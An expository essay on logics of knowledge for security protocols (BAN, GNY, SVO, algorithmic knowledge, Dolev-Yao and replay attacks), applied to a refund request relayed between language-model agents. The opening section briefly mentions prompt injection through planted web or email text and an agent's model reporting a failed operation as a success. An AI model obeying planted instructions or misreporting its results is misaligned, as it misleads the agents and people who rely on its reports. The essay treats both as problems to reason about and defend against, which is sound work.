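# Logics of Knowledge from Security Protocols, and What AI Agents Can Know and Say

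## The question and the model of agents exchanging messages

Logics of authentication are formal languages for stating what the parties to an exchange of messages have, know and believe, and for working out how each new message changes that. Logicians and security researchers have developed them since the late 1980s, mainly to check cryptographic protocols, which are short scripted exchanges that let two computers establish whom they are talking to and agree on a secret key. These logics rest on the idea that many security properties are claims about knowledge. In *Knowledge and Security*, a survey of the field, Pucella (2013) interprets confidentiality as the requirement that only authorized agents know a piece of information, and authentication as the requirement that an agent know the identity of the party it is dealing with. An agent is any party that sends and receives messages, such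 as a person, a program or an AI system. Older papers usually call it a "principal".

AI agents built on language models now send one another requests and reports, and the same questions arise about them. *PCM* (Ghosh 2026), a proposal for messages that carry their own evidence, gives an example in which agent A asks agent B to refund $120 on order 81. A says that Alice, a person who can authorize refunds, approved up to $200 for this order, that the refund tests passed, and that A itself fetched the order from the company's server. B has only A's word for these statements. A may have read a web page or email containing planted instructions (an attack known as prompt injection). A's language model may have reported a failed operation as a success. Another process may be sending messages in A's name. Checking a cryptographic signature on the message protects B against an impostor but not against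 the other two problems, because a misled agent can still sign a false statement.

"Can B trust this message?" is too coarse a question to make progress with. Four narrower ones hide in it:

- What text does A have? It may hold Alice's approval word for word, or only a summary, or nothing.
- What facts does A know? Holding a text that reads "approved" is compatible with Alice never having approved anything.
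- Who really said each thing? The statement about the approval has two possible speakers, A who reports it and Alice whose words A claims to report.
- Why should B believe it? Even if A does know that the tests passed, B may have no way to tell that A knows.

The answers can come apart in almost any combination, which is why the logics have separate operators for them.

A and B are language-model agents. Each combines a language model, which reads one stream of text and produces more text to follow it, with ordinary software that assembles the stream. The software strings together the operator's standing instructions, the user's request, messages from other agents, the results of earlier actions and the model's own earlier output. Role labels in the stream mark which parts come from the system, the user, a tool or the model itself. To act, the model writes a request for a tool in an agreed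 format, and the software runs the tool (a web request, a test suite, a payment) and appends the result. Many agents also have stored memory, which consists of files or database entries that the software saves in one session and can paste into the stream in a later one. So when A reports that the tests passed, the report may be based on text under a tool label, on a saved note, or on nothing.

### Runs, points and knowledge

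To say exactly what B knows after reading A's message, we need a description of everything that could have happened. The usual description comes from the theory of distributed systems. *An Epistemic Foundation for Authentication Logics* (Halpern, van der Meyden and Pucella, 2017) adapts it to security protocols as follows.

At each moment every agent is in some local state, which contains all the information the agent has access to. The environment also has a state, which covers facts that matter to the analysis but that perhaps no agent has on record, such as whether Alice really approved. A global state consists of all these states together. A run is a function from times 0, 1, 2, … to global states, so it describes one complete possible history of the whole system. A point, written (r, m), is a run r together with a time m. The analyst chooses which runs count as possible, and the system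 is the set of those runs.

For agents that exchange messages, Halpern and colleagues take the local state at time m to be a list ⟨e0, e1, …, em⟩. e0 holds what the agent starts with, typically some keys, and each later entry is the set of messages the agent sent and received in that round. The record of a sent message names the intended recipient, but the record of a received message, recv(s), contains only the string s, because the receiver may be unable to tell who sent it.

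Write r_i(m) for agent i's local state at the point (r, m). Two points are indistinguishable to i if i's local state is the same at both:

(r, m) ~_i (r′, m′) exactly when r_i(m) = r′_i(m′).

Agent i knows a fact φ at a point, written K_i φ, if φ is true at every point that i cannot distinguish from that one. Since every point is indistinguishable from itself, an agent can know only truths. An agent also counts as knowing everything that follows from its local state, even if it never works it out. This idealization causes problems when the definition is applied to real agents.

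A small example shows how much depends on the set of runs. Let φ be "Alice approved the refund" and let s be the string A uses to state φ. At most one message is sent, in round 1, and three histories matter.

| Run | Alice approved? | What A does in round 1 | B's local state at time 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| r1 | yes | sends s | ⟨e0, {recv(s)}⟩ |
| r2 | no | sends nothing | ⟨e0, ∅⟩ |
| r3 | no | sends s | ⟨e0, {recv(s)}⟩ |

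Suppose first that the system contains just r1 and r2, so that A sends s only when Alice has approved. At time 0 B's local state is ⟨e0⟩ in both runs. φ is true in one and false in the other, so B does not know φ. At time 1 in run r1, B has received s. No point of r2 has that local state, so φ is true at every point B cannot rule out, and K_B φ holds. The message has taught B the fact. (In r2 the silence teaches B something as well, namely that Alice did not approve. That lesson would vanish if messages could get lost, because a run with an approval and a lost message would look the same to B.)

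Suppose we replace r2 with r3, in which A sends s although Alice never approved. At time 1, B's local state is the same in r1 and r3, but φ is true only in r1. So at (r1, 1) B does not know φ, even though φ is true, A is telling the truth, and s is the same string that gave B knowledge when the alternative was r2. Reading s more closely would not help, because what B learns from a message depends on what A would have sent in other circumstances. To know φ, B needs some reason to exclude r3.

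A may know more than B. If A's e0 contains a reliable record of the approval in r1 and none in r3, then A's local states in the two runs differ, and A knows φ in r1 in either system. Knowledge operators can also be nested. In the first system, K_B K_A φ holds at (r1, 1), which means that B knows that A knows φ. Pucella gives an example from key exchange where nested knowledge fails because one party knows the new key but does not know that its partner knows it too.

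Another run shows why the third of the four questions needs separate treatment. Let r4 be a run in which Alice approved, A stays silent, and some other program sends s to B. In a system consisting of r1 and r4, B knows at time 1 that Alice approved, because she did so in both runs, but it does not know that A sent the message, because A is silent in r4.

### Keys, nonces and the attacker

Cryptography helps by making some strings hard to produce, which removes runs like r4 from the set of possibilities. An encryption scheme has, for every key k, a function that turns a text into a ciphertext and another that turns the ciphertext back into the text. The message m encrypted under k is usually written {m}_k. In a shared-key scheme, the same key encrypts and decrypts, so both parties must have it. In a public-key scheme, each agent publishes one half of a key pair and keeps the other private.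 Anyone can encrypt a message for A with A's public key, and only A can decrypt it.

The two kinds of encryption differ in whether they let the recipient identify the sender. In *A Logic of Authentication*, Burrows, Abadi and Needham (1989) state the shared-key principle informally: if you believe that only you and Joe know a key, you ought to believe that any message you receive encrypted with it comes originally from Joe. A message encrypted with B's public key gives B no such assurance, because everyone has that key. Digital signatures provide this assurance by using the key pair in the other direction. A signs with its private key, and anyone can check the signature with A's public key.

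The principle needs the word "originally" because an encrypted message shows only that Joe produced it at some time, perhaps last year, and someone who recorded it can send it again. The standard defence against such replays is a nonce, a value generated for one exchange. B sends A a large random number it has never used before. If a reply arrives that depends on the number, A must have composed it after B sent the number. Halpern and colleagues point out that the literature tends to blur two properties involved here, freshness and unpredictability. A nonce is fresh if nobody has used it before, and unpredictable if nobody can guess it. A counter, for example, can be fresh but predictable.

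The Needham-Schroeder shared-key protocol, published in 1978, shows how easily a designer can get this wrong. *The Logic of Authentication Protocols* (Syverson and Cervesato, 2001) describes the protocol. A and B want a new session key k from a trusted server S. A already shares a long-term key KA with S, and B shares KB with S. The nonces are n_A and n_B.

1. A → S: A, B, n_A
2. S → A: {n_A, B, k, {k, A}_KB}_KA
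3. A → B: {k, A}_KB
4. B → A: {n_B}_k
5. A → B: {n_B − 1}_k

In step 2 the server returns A's nonce, the new key, and a sealed package. A cannot open the package and passes it on to B in step 3. Steps 4 and 5 let B check that its partner can use the key. A is safe against replays because its nonce comes back in step 2, but B has no such protection because nothing in the package depends on a value B chose.

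In 1981 Denning and Sacco turned this into an attack. An attacker records the package from an old session and takes as long as necessary to obtain that session's key k. It then sends B the old package, receives B's challenge {n_B}_k, decrypts it, subtracts one and replies. B now believes it shares a good key with A, although A is not present. An agent could catch replays by recording every message it ever sent or received, but Pucella notes that this takes too many resources to be practical. The remedy is to have B contribute a nonce before the server makes the package.

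*On the Security of Public Key Protocols* (Dolev and Yao, 1983) contrasted passive eavesdroppers, who only tap the line, with an active saboteur who impersonates users or alters messages. The attacker that protocol designers now usually assume, named after Dolev and Yao, controls the network. Every message between honest parties passes through its hands, and it can read, alter, redirect or withhold each one. It can also split messages into parts, join parts into new messages, and encrypt or decrypt with any key it has. It cannot break encryption, so without the key it learns nothing about what a ciphertext contains. This restriction is justified because any flaw such an attacker can exploit is in the protocol itself, and a stronger cipher will not remove it.

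The attacker may also be what Pucella calls an insider, a registered user whom others contact in good faith. A second Needham-Schroeder protocol, based on public keys, is secure against outsiders but not against insiders. A opens a session with the insider by sending it A's name and a nonce. The insider decrypts these and encrypts them again for B, so it appears to B as A. Only A can read B's answer, so the insider forwards it to A. A, still believing that it is talking to the insider, decrypts B's nonce and sends it back, and the insider passes it to B. A has followed every rule but has still helped to deceive B. The repair is for B to include its own name in its answer, so that A notices the name is not the insider's.

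In the refund case, the suspect is instead the sending agent, which Ghosh assumes an adversary fully controls through planted text, malicious code or a stolen credential. Even if every key on the connection between A and B is secret and every nonce is fresh, the statement about Alice may be false. Protocol designers mostly worried about outsiders attacking the communication between two honest parties. Whether their logics can help B depends largely on how deeply that concern is built into them.

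### How the logics arose

In the February 1990 journal article *A Logic of Authentication* (their longer research report has the same title), Burrows, Abadi and Needham called protocol design "extremely error prone" and found redundancies or security flaws in most of the published protocols. Needham was himself one of the two designers of the flawed 1978 protocol. The three had first presented their logic in March 1988, and it soon became known by their initials, BAN. An analyst using BAN restates each message as a formula expressing its intended meaning, writes down what each party believes at the start, and derives what each believes at the end. The main operators are *believes*, *sees*, *said*, *controls* (has authority over) and *fresh*, and a few rules connect them. For instance, a party that sees a message encrypted under a shared key can come to believe that the other key holder once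 said it.

Applied to the 1978 protocol, the method locates the weak spot but does not display the attack. A's belief that k is a good key follows from ordinary assumptions. For B, the analyst can derive only that "the server once said that k is good", unless they add the premise that B believes this statement to be fresh. Syverson and Cervesato call this premise dubious, and Denning and Sacco's attacker exploits it.

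Burrows and colleagues acknowledged that their logic, BAN, does not handle untrustworthy parties, detect weak encryption, or detect when a protocol reveals a secret. Nessett published a counterexample involving the last of these omissions in 1990. In it, A sends B a session key encrypted under A's private key, so anyone with A's public key can read it, yet BAN's rules lead to the conclusion that both sides believe the key is good. Burrows and colleagues replied that the example starts from an absurd assumption, since A could hardly believe in a key it had just published. That is a fair defense of the rules, but it leaves the analyst with no formal way to detect an absurd assumption, which could do real harm in a less blatant case.

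*Reasoning about belief in cryptographic protocols* (Gong, Needham and Yahalom, 1990) introduced GNY, a later version of BAN logic that separates possession from belief, so an agent can send data it has but does not believe. *A Semantics for a Logic of Authentication* (Abadi and Tuttle, 1991) defined belief by what holds across possible situations and removed the built-in assumption that agents believe what they send. *On Unifying Some Cryptographic Protocol Logics* (Syverson and van Oorschot, 1994) combined these systems with a logic for jointly computed keys. The resulting logic, SVO, is sound over a single model of local states and runs. In 2017, Halpern and colleagues defined the BAN operators in terms of knowledge, time and probability, and allowed an agent to be unsure which message a string encodes.

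The model of runs and points came late to this family of logics. In BAN's original semantics, an agent's state included an explicit list of formulas, and the agent believed a formula if it was on the list. Abadi and Tuttle found this hard to relate to any standard account of computation or belief. In a model with runs, "said" can be defined without assuming that the speaker is honest. Halpern and colleagues treat honesty as a condition that a system may or may not satisfy. Of the BAN rules they examine, only the step from "A recently said it" to "A believes it" needs an honest speaker.

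## Having a message: what an agent can take apart and build

Whether agent A has the text of Alice's approval depends only on A's own local state, so checking it doesn't require comparing possible runs. This makes possession the simplest notion in the authentication logics, and according to Pucella most methods for checking protocols use no other notion of knowledge. An agent can possess things that are neither true nor false, such as a key, a nonce or a sealed package.

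The usual definition treats messages as symbolic expressions. The basic ones are plaintexts and keys. Larger ones come from joining x and y into a pair (x, y), or from encrypting x under a key k to get {x}_k. Let H be the set of messages and keys that an agent has received or started with. Three further sets grow out of H:

- Parts(H) is everything that H contains. Each member of H is in Parts(H). If (x, y) is in Parts(H), so are x and y. If {x}_k is in Parts(H), so is x.
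- Analyzed(H) is everything the agent can get at. Each member of H is in Analyzed(H). If (x, y) is in Analyzed(H), so are x and y. If {x}_k and k are both in Analyzed(H), so is x.
- Synthesized(H) is everything the agent can build. Each member of H is in Synthesized(H). If x and y are in Synthesized(H), so is (x, y). If x and k are in Synthesized(H), so is {x}_k.

Each is the smallest set that obeys its rules, so an expression gets in only through a chain of steps that starts from H. Parts and Analyzed differ in a single condition, which is that Analyzed demands the key before it releases the contents of an encrypted message. (These rules are for shared keys. With public keys, opening {x}_k takes the matching private key.)

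Pucella compares plaintexts to stones and encrypted messages to locked boxes. You have whatever you can hold. You can hold a locked box, but you have the stone inside only if you can open the box and take it out. In this analogy, the messages an agent has are those in Analyzed(H).

### A worked example

Suppose an agent has collected a key, a second key encrypted under the first, and a pair of encrypted texts:

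H = { k1, {k2}_k1, ({m}_k2, {n}_k3) }

Parts(H) includes k2, m and n, since all occur inside H. It does not include k3, because the key used to encrypt a message is not part of the encrypted contents. The rules for Analyzed(H) give the following.

1. The agent has k1, {k2}_k1 and the pair, because they are in H.
2. Using k1, it opens {k2}_k1 and obtains k2.
3. It splits the pair into {m}_k2 and {n}_k3.
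4. Using k2, it opens {m}_k2 and obtains m.

After that, no rule produces anything new. The agent can't obtain n because it has no way to get k3. It can still store, copy or pass on the encrypted text {n}_k3. In the Needham-Schroeder protocol, A is in the same position when it forwards B a message that only B can decrypt.

The agent can send any message in Synthesized(Analyzed(H)), which means it first takes apart all it can and then builds from the pieces. Both stages are necessary, because m is not in Synthesized(H) and becomes available only after the agent has taken something apart. The agent can build {m}_k1 because m and k1 are both in Analyzed(H), but it cannot build {n}_k1, because it has not received that message and does not have n to encrypt. It can encrypt {n}_k3 with k1 to get {{n}_k3}_k1, but a recipient who decrypts this with k1 gets {n}_k3, which is still encrypted.

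### Seeing and sending

The example suggests two definitions of having a message. Having a message could mean being able to see it, which gives the set Analyzed(H), or being able to send it, which gives Synthesized(Analyzed(H)). The second set is larger, because an agent can send anything it can see.

The definition by sending is convenient for proofs. The Inductive Method, a technique for verifying protocols with a theorem prover, uses it to show that a secret stays secret. The analyst writes rules that generate every possible run, including rules that let the attacker send anything it can build, and then proves that the attacker never sends the secret in any run. This proves secrecy because an attacker that obtained the secret would send it in some continuation of that run.

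In reality, anyone can send any plaintext or key. Suppose Alice protects her account with a four-digit code. An attacker can send all 10,000 codes, so if the ability to send a code counts as knowing it, the attacker knows Alice's code. The rules above avoid this result by letting agents build messages only from what they received or started with. Pucella remarks that such a restriction can be difficult to justify, and it is false as a description of what agents can do.

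The problem is worse with language-model agents. A's model can write "Alice approved up to $200" whether or not any such text has reached it, so B can't infer what A has from A's ability to produce the sentence. Only the definition by seeing suits the refund request, because it depends on whether the text reached A.

### Possession, belief and recognition

BAN logic handles data and statements with the same operators. One of its rules goes from "Q said X, and X is fresh" to "Q believes X", whatever X is. If X is a nonce, the rule implies that Q believes a number. Mao and Boyd object that one can believe that a number is a nonce, or that it is fresh, but one cannot believe the number. *Formal Methods for the Analysis of Authentication Protocols* (Rubin and Honeyman, 1993), a survey of the early logics, reports their objection.

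The GNY logic of Gong and colleagues gives each agent a set of possessions and a set of beliefs. An agent possesses whatever it receives. If it possesses X and Y, it also possesses the pair (X, Y) and any function of X and Y that it can compute, so the rules cover both taking messages apart and building them. In *A semantics for BAN logic*, an agent may possess a key and decrypt messages with it without any belief about whose key it is.

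GNY also addresses how an agent can tell that decryption has worked. The rules for Analyzed assume that it can, and BAN makes the same assumption. But decrypting a string with the wrong key still yields a string, usually a meaningless one, so the assumption holds only if encrypted messages contain enough redundancy. GNY drops the assumption and represents whether a message is recognizable to the agent, meaning that the agent has expectations about its content or format that it can check. If an agent believes that X is recognizable, it also believes that any pair containing X and any computable function of X are recognizable. Suppose B decrypts a reply and finds its own nonce next to an unfamiliar session key. B recognizes the nonce, and so recognizes the whole reply. If the reply had contained only the session key, which is a random string, B would have had nothing to check.

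A hash is a short value that anyone can compute from a text X but that nobody can use to recover X. One GNY rule is too strong because it lets an agent who possesses the hash of X conclude that X is recognizable. Syverson and van Oorschot object that without X, the agent may not know that it has a hash of X rather than some other message or a random string. In their own logic, SVO, an agent *comprehends* roughly those messages it can trace back to unencrypted text it has seen, and a placeholder stands for the others. The agent in the worked example comprehends its pair as ({m}_k2, ∗), where ∗ marks a part that the agent can see is there but cannot identify.

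Rubin and Honeyman explain that a protocol can pass analysis in both BAN and GNY even if it has P send Q a third party's password that P has no way of having. Gong later added a rule that the analyst may infer that Q received a message only if P was *eligible* to send it, meaning that P possessed it. With Gong's additions, the analyst can also catch protocols in which P reports a belief it does not hold. This is a useful test of whether honest agents could carry out a protocol, but it does not stop a confused or dishonest agent from sending the report anyway.

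### Knowledge as the output of a procedure

*Modeling Adversaries in a Logic for Security Protocol Analysis* (Halpern and Pucella, 2012) shows why the obvious way to define possession with the knowledge operator K_i, instead of the special sets, fails. Let has_i(x) mean that x occurs somewhere in a message that i has received, whether or not i can open that message, which matches Parts. In the worked example, the agent has received {n}_k3, and it has received the same message at every point where its local state is the same. So K_i has_i(n) is true, and the agent "knows" that it has a text it cannot read. Under K_i, an agent knows everything that follows from its local state (logical omniscience), including, in this case, a fact that it cannot work out without k3.

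Their remedy is algorithmic knowledge, which Halpern had earlier developed with Moses and Vardi. Each agent i has a *knowledge algorithm* that takes a formula φ and i's local state and returns "Yes", "No" or, if it lacks the resources to decide, "?". The agent explicitly knows φ, written X_i φ, exactly when the algorithm returns "Yes". Secrecy of n from i then becomes ¬X_i has_i(n), meaning that i cannot compute that it has n. The formula K_A ¬X_i has_i(n) combines the two operators to express that A knows i cannot compute this, which is the kind of assurance A wants from a protocol.

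Nothing so far requires the procedure's answers to be correct. A procedure that always returned "Yes" would give its agent explicit knowledge of every formula, including the false ones. A procedure is *sound* if, at every point and for every φ, "Yes" implies K_i φ and "No" implies ¬K_i φ. A procedure that always returns "?" is therefore sound, even though it is uninformative.

The Dolev-Yao attacker now becomes one algorithm among many. To decide whether it has x, it proceeds like this:

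1. Start with the keys it had at the beginning. If x is one of them, return "Yes".
2. Go through all received and intercepted messages, open whatever the current keys can open, and add any keys found inside. Repeat until a pass turns up no new key.
3. Search every message for x, opening only the encryptions whose keys it has. If x turns up, return "Yes". Otherwise return "?".

In the worked example, the search starts with k1, finds k2 on the first pass, and finds nothing more on the next. It then returns "Yes" for m and "?" for n. Halpern and Pucella prove that the algorithm returns "Yes" for exactly those messages that the rules for taking messages apart can produce, and that these answers are correct. The algorithm always returns "?" for questions about what other agents have, so an attacker that has just sent B a key in the clear still does not explicitly know that B has the key.

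Modeling a different attacker means changing the algorithm, not the logic. An extreme example is a protocol called Duck-Duck-Goose, in which an agent sends out its secret key one bit at a time. A listener who knows the protocol has the key once the last bit arrives. The Dolev-Yao algorithm never finds it, because the key is not a part of any one message. A better algorithm records the bits and returns "Yes" when they make up the complete key. Giving the Dolev-Yao attacker an extra operation that joins bits into keys would make it too powerful, because after seeing one 0 and one 1 it could construct every possible key and read every encrypted message. The listener in Duck-Duck-Goose can construct the right key because it has learned which bits to join and in what order.

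The procedure can also be a set of deduction rules, a middle option between one fixed attacker and arbitrary programs. In Pucella's *Deductive Algorithmic Knowledge*, each agent starts with its observations, for example that it received a certain message, and explicitly knows whatever the rules derive from them. The Dolev-Yao attacker needs four rules for taking messages apart and three more for building them. In one of Pucella's examples, the attacker has intercepted m encrypted under k1, and the key that opens it encrypted under k2. The attacker knows implicitly, but not explicitly, that it has m. Once it also intercepts the key that opens the second message, the rules derive that it has m, so it knows this explicitly too.

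Using rules helps because each one translates directly into an axiom about X_i, whereas nothing general holds of arbitrary algorithms. For a single agent, deciding whether a formula about implicit and explicit knowledge can be true in some model is NP-complete, as it is for ordinary propositional logic. With several agents the problem is PSPACE-complete, which is generally thought to be harder, but the logic of K_i alone is already PSPACE-complete in that case. These results assume that the deduction rules are not fixed in advance. If the analyst fixes rules that are hard to apply, the problem can become arbitrarily hard. The Dolev-Yao rules for taking messages apart are easy to apply, since deciding whether they derive a given message takes only polynomial time.

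### Attackers who guess

Halpern and Pucella also adapt a model by Lowe in which the attacker guesses weak passwords. In a simple login, the server sends Alice a random challenge c, and she replies with {c}_p, where p is her password. An eavesdropper who has c and {c}_p cannot derive p using the rules for Analyzed, but can pick a guess g, compute {c}_g and compare the result with {c}_p. If they match, the guess was right. The attacker does all of this on their own computer, so the server cannot count the wrong guesses and lock the account.

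In Lowe's model, an attacker can check a guess if it can derive some value with the guess but not without it, and can then confirm that value. The attacker can confirm the value if it already has the value, as with {c}_p here, if it can derive the same value in a second way, or if the value is a key whose inverse it can also derive.

Let p be a four-digit code, with all 10,000 codes equally likely. An attacker that checks 100 different codes has a 1 in 100 chance of finding the right one. A computer that checks all 10,000 at a thousand per second is certain to find the code within ten seconds. If p is instead a random 128-bit key, there are about 3.4 × 10^38 possibilities, and a computer making a billion checks a second would need about 10^22 years to try them all.

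In both cases the attacker has received a challenge and its encryption, so the symbolic analysis treats them identically. The definition of Analyzed is too strict, because under it the attacker never has p, even when p is a four-digit code. K_i is too permissive. The attacker implicitly knows p as soon as only one value fits what it has seen, even if finding that value would take longer than the age of the universe. To get a sensible answer in both cases, we have to specify how many guesses the attacker can make. What an agent can know therefore depends on its computing power as well as the data it has received, and X_i can represent this because the algorithm is part of the model. Halpern and Pucella suggest also including runs for every attacker in a class, such as all attackers whose computations take polynomial time. Computational cryptography, which treats messages as strings of bits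 and attackers as efficient programs, usually states its guarantees for all attackers in such a class.

Random guessing raises a technical problem, because the same algorithm in the same local state may return "Yes" on one occasion and "?" on another. Halpern and Pucella (2005), in *Probabilistic Algorithmic Knowledge*, solve it by giving the algorithm a sequence of coin tosses as an additional input. Given the sequence, the answer is fixed, and the probability that an agent explicitly knows φ is the probability of the sequences that lead to "Yes". They apply this to a Dolev-Yao attacker that adds r randomly chosen keys to those it already has. Let N be the number of possible keys and K the number of different keys used in the intercepted messages, with K less than half of N. Unless the attacker is bound to obtain a message anyway, its chance of obtaining it is below

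1 − e^(−2rK/N).

For r = 100, K = 1 and N = 10,000, the bound is just under 2 percent, about twice the exact figure. Though loose, it is enough to show that guessing hardly helps when there are many keys.

This guessing attacker is still sound, since it returns "Yes" only after it has found the message, but many useful procedures are not sound. In another of Halpern and Pucella's examples, Bob wants to find out whether a coin is fair or double-headed. His procedure tosses it once and returns "Yes, double-headed" if it lands heads. The answer is always "Yes" for a double-headed coin, and "Yes" half the time for a fair one. To measure how strongly a "Yes" supports each hypothesis, Halpern and Pucella divide the probability of "Yes" under that hypothesis by the sum of its probabilities under both. For "double-headed", this gives 1/(1 + 1/2) = 2/3. This is a weight of evidence, not the probability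 that the coin is double-headed, which also depends on how common such coins are. If one coin in a thousand is double-headed, a single "Yes" raises the probability only to about one in 500.

A language model used to check whether its input contains Alice's approval is a procedure of this unsound kind. Its "Yes" is evidence, and the strength of that evidence depends on how often the model returns "Yes" when the input contains no approval.

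### What the definitions presuppose

The rules for Analyzed assume that an agent needs the key to extract anything from an encrypted message. But Halpern and Pucella (2012) note that some protocols that are secure against a Dolev-Yao attacker fail with particular encryption schemes. A simple case is encryption by exclusive-or, which compares two strings of bits and writes 1 wherever they differ. The message 1010 under the key 0110 becomes 1100. Anyone who knows the message and sees the ciphertext can combine 1010 with 1100 in the same way to get the key, 0110. The rules for Analyzed don't let an agent derive k from x and {x}_k. Syverson and van Oorschot mention a published attack on the TMN protocol that exploited this kind of symmetry.

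The definitions also assume that every message has one fixed structure. {x}_k and {y}_j are the same message only if x = y and k = j, and a recipient can see whether it is holding a pair or an encryption. Halpern and Pucella point out that in most concrete encryption schemes, different combinations of plaintext and key can produce the same ciphertext. English fits the assumption even less well. The sentence "Alice has not approved the refund" contains the words "approved the refund", while a faithful paraphrase of her approval may contain none of the words she used. For a language-model agent, then, we can use these sets to tell whether it has an exact string, such as an order number or a signed approval, but not whether it has the content of what Alice wrote.

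Finally, these logics assume that an agent never loses what it has. In Halpern and Pucella's model, an agent's local state is a history that in each round either stays the same or gains one event. In Pucella's deductive version, new observations can add to explicit knowledge but never remove any. Syverson and van Oorschot likewise assume that the keys and functions available to an agent never decrease during a run. Under these assumptions, an agent that has received a message has it from then on, provided it can open the message. A language-model agent's input can lose text from one step to the next, so the agent may have received a message that it no longer has.

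## Knowing a fact: what an agent can conclude from what it has seen

Agents who have exactly the same text can end up knowing different facts. A card puzzle shows this without any cryptography.

Alice and Betty each draw three cards from a pack numbered 0 to 6, and Eve gets the last one. Alice and Betty want to learn each other's cards, but Eve hears everything they say. Suppose Alice holds 0, 1 and 2, Betty holds 3, 4 and 5, and Eve holds 6. In the Seven Hands protocol, which Pucella describes, Alice announces that her hand is one of these:

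012, 034, 056, 135, 146, 236, 245

Alice lists the seven hands in numerical order so that their order doesn't reveal which one is hers. Betty crosses out every hand that contains one of her own cards. Only 012 remains, so she knows Alice's hand and, by elimination, Eve's card. This would have worked whatever Betty held, because each of the six false hands contains two of the four cards that Alice lacks. Betty has three of those four, so at least one card in every false hand is hers. Betty then announces that Eve has the 6, and Alice can work out Betty's hand.

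Eve can cross out only the hands that contain a 6, which leaves 012, 034, 135 and 245. Each of the six cards she lacks appears in two of these four hands, so she does not know where any of them is. Pucella concludes that Eve has no information about Alice's hand, which is slightly too strong. The announcement reduced the possible hands from 20 to four. Each remaining hand contains exactly one of 0 and 5, so Eve also knows that Alice and Betty have one each.

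All three players possess the same list of seven hands. Betty learns more than Eve because her own cards rule out more runs. Her conclusion also depends on Alice including her real hand on the list in every run.

An agent can also know that one of two things is true without knowing which. The Dining Cryptographers protocol, another of Pucella's examples, relies on this. Someone has paid anonymously for Alice, Betty and Charlene's dinner, either one of them or the US National Security Agency. They want to find out whether one of them paid, without revealing which one. Each pair tosses a coin that only those two can see. Each woman then announces whether her two coins differ, but if she paid, she announces the opposite. If nobody reverses her answer, the number of "differ" announcements is even, because each coin affects two of them. A single reversal makes the number odd. If it is odd and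 Betty did not pay, she knows that Alice or Charlene did. She can't tell which without seeing the coin those two share, because heads would mean that one of them paid and tails that the other did.

### What encryption does to the definition

In these puzzles, we can safely assume that the players draw every conclusion that follows from what they have seen, but the same assumption gives absurd results with encryption. Cohen and Dam's *A Completeness Result for BAN Logic* gives an example with two runs. In the first, agent B encrypts its own name under a key k and sends A the result, {B}_k. In the second, agent C encrypts its own name under a different key k′ and sends A {C}_k′. A has neither key, so it should not be able to tell who wrote to it. But {B}_k and {C}_k′ are different messages, so A's local state differs between the runs. By the standard definition, A therefore knows in the first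 run that the message came from B and contains B's name.

Even with more runs, an agent still knows under K_i that {B}_k contains B's name, because K_i makes agents logically omniscient. The standard definition always obeys the rule of normality, under which an agent that knows F also knows F′ if F implies F′ in every possible case. Cohen and Dam give a second example. If nobody has sent m before, nobody has sent {m}_k either, so an agent that knows m is new also counts as knowing that {m}_k is new, even if it cannot tell that this ciphertext contains m.

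In the two-run example, a good definition of knowledge should imply that A knows it received this particular ciphertext but does not know that B's name is in it. The standard definition wrongly implies that A knows both. Algorithmic knowledge avoids this problem by adding a different operator, X_i. Three other repairs keep K_i and change either how we compare runs or which runs we include.

### Blanking out what the agent cannot read

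Abadi and Tuttle replace every ciphertext that the agent cannot open with a blank, which Pucella writes □, and then compare local states. In both of Cohen and Dam's runs, A's state becomes "received □". A cannot tell the runs apart, so it does not know who sent the message or what it contains.

Pucella uses this definition to connect knowledge with possession. If i possesses m in the sense of Analyzed, then K_i has_i(m) is true, where has_i(m) again means that m occurs somewhere in i's messages, readable or not. The converse requires a richness condition. For every ciphertext {m}_k that i receives and cannot open, there must be another state in which i has instead received some {m′}_k′ with different contents and a different key. Otherwise, i may be able to infer the contents from the ciphertext's arrival. For example, if the only encrypted message that B ever receives in any run is "yes",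 then B knows what it contains without opening it. The definition correctly counts this as knowledge, so K_i matches possession only in systems where such inferences are impossible.

Blanking has three costs:

- **The agent can no longer recognize a repeated ciphertext.** A real agent can see that the same unreadable string has arrived twice, but two blanks look the same whether or not the strings behind them match.
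- **The agent loses knowledge of what it received.** A no longer knows that it received {B}_k, because in a run that looks the same it received {C}_k′. Abadi and Tuttle accept this, and their axioms let an agent believe that it sees {m}_k only if it has k. Cohen and Dam object that BAN's message-meaning rule takes for granted that agents know which messages they have received.
- **The rule of normality still holds.** An agent that knows m is new still counts as knowing that {m}_k is new.

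Pucella mentions that repeated ciphertexts could be handled by giving each one a blank with its own label. But if the labels differ between runs, A can use them to tell the runs apart, and the original problem returns. To avoid this, we would have to ignore which label is which when comparing states.

### Matching ciphertexts across runs

Cohen and Dam's own definition works in roughly this way. They compare two runs by means of a permutation ρ, which assigns to each message in one run a counterpart in the other. The permutation must meet these conditions:

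- It leaves names and other plain text unchanged.
- The counterpart of a pair (x, y) is the pair of the counterparts, (ρ(x), ρ(y)).
- If A has the key k, the counterpart of {x}_k is {ρ(x)}_ρ(k). Ciphertexts under other keys can have any ciphertext as their counterpart, within the limits set by the other conditions.
- It turns A's local history in the first run into A's local history in the second.

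A knows that m has some property if the counterpart of m has that property in every run that can be matched with the actual one in this way.

In the two-run example, let ρ swap {B}_k and {C}_k′. We now get the right answers about what A knows. A knows that it received {B}_k, because it received the counterpart, {C}_k′, in the other run. A does not know that it received something containing B's name, because the name is its own counterpart and nothing A received in the other run contains it.

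Unlike in standard modal logic, under this definition we do not evaluate the same statement in every run, and agents do not know every theorem. In *Logical Omniscience in the Semantics of BAN Logic*, Cohen and Dam show that a weaker rule, which they call crypto normality, still holds. If F implies F′, then an agent that knows F also knows F′, provided it uses all the keys that appear in the two statements. Their completeness paper also gives axioms from which one can derive exactly the formulas valid under this definition, as long as the set of possible messages is finite.

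Crypto normality still lets an agent know the contents of some messages that it cannot open. In the Needham-Schroeder shared-key protocol, the server sends A the message {n_A, B, k, {k, A}_KB}_KA. A cannot open the last part, {k, A}_KB, because it does not have KB. But A knows from the protocol that whenever the server sends a message of the form {n_A, B, k, x}_KA, x contains k and A's name. This rule can be stated using only the key KA, which A has, so A can apply it to whatever it finds in place of x and know the contents of {k, A}_KB.

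### Strings and what they encode

Halpern and colleagues keep the standard definition of K_i and change the runs. Messages travel over the network as strings of symbols. Whether a string s is the encryption of m under k is a separate fact, written [{m}_k] = s, and it can vary from run to run. In reality, the encryption scheme fixes which string encrypts m under k, so runs in which [{m}_k] is some other string are mathematically impossible. The analyst includes them to represent what the agent cannot rule out. An agent without k knows that it received s, because s is in its local state, but it does not know that s encodes {m}_k.

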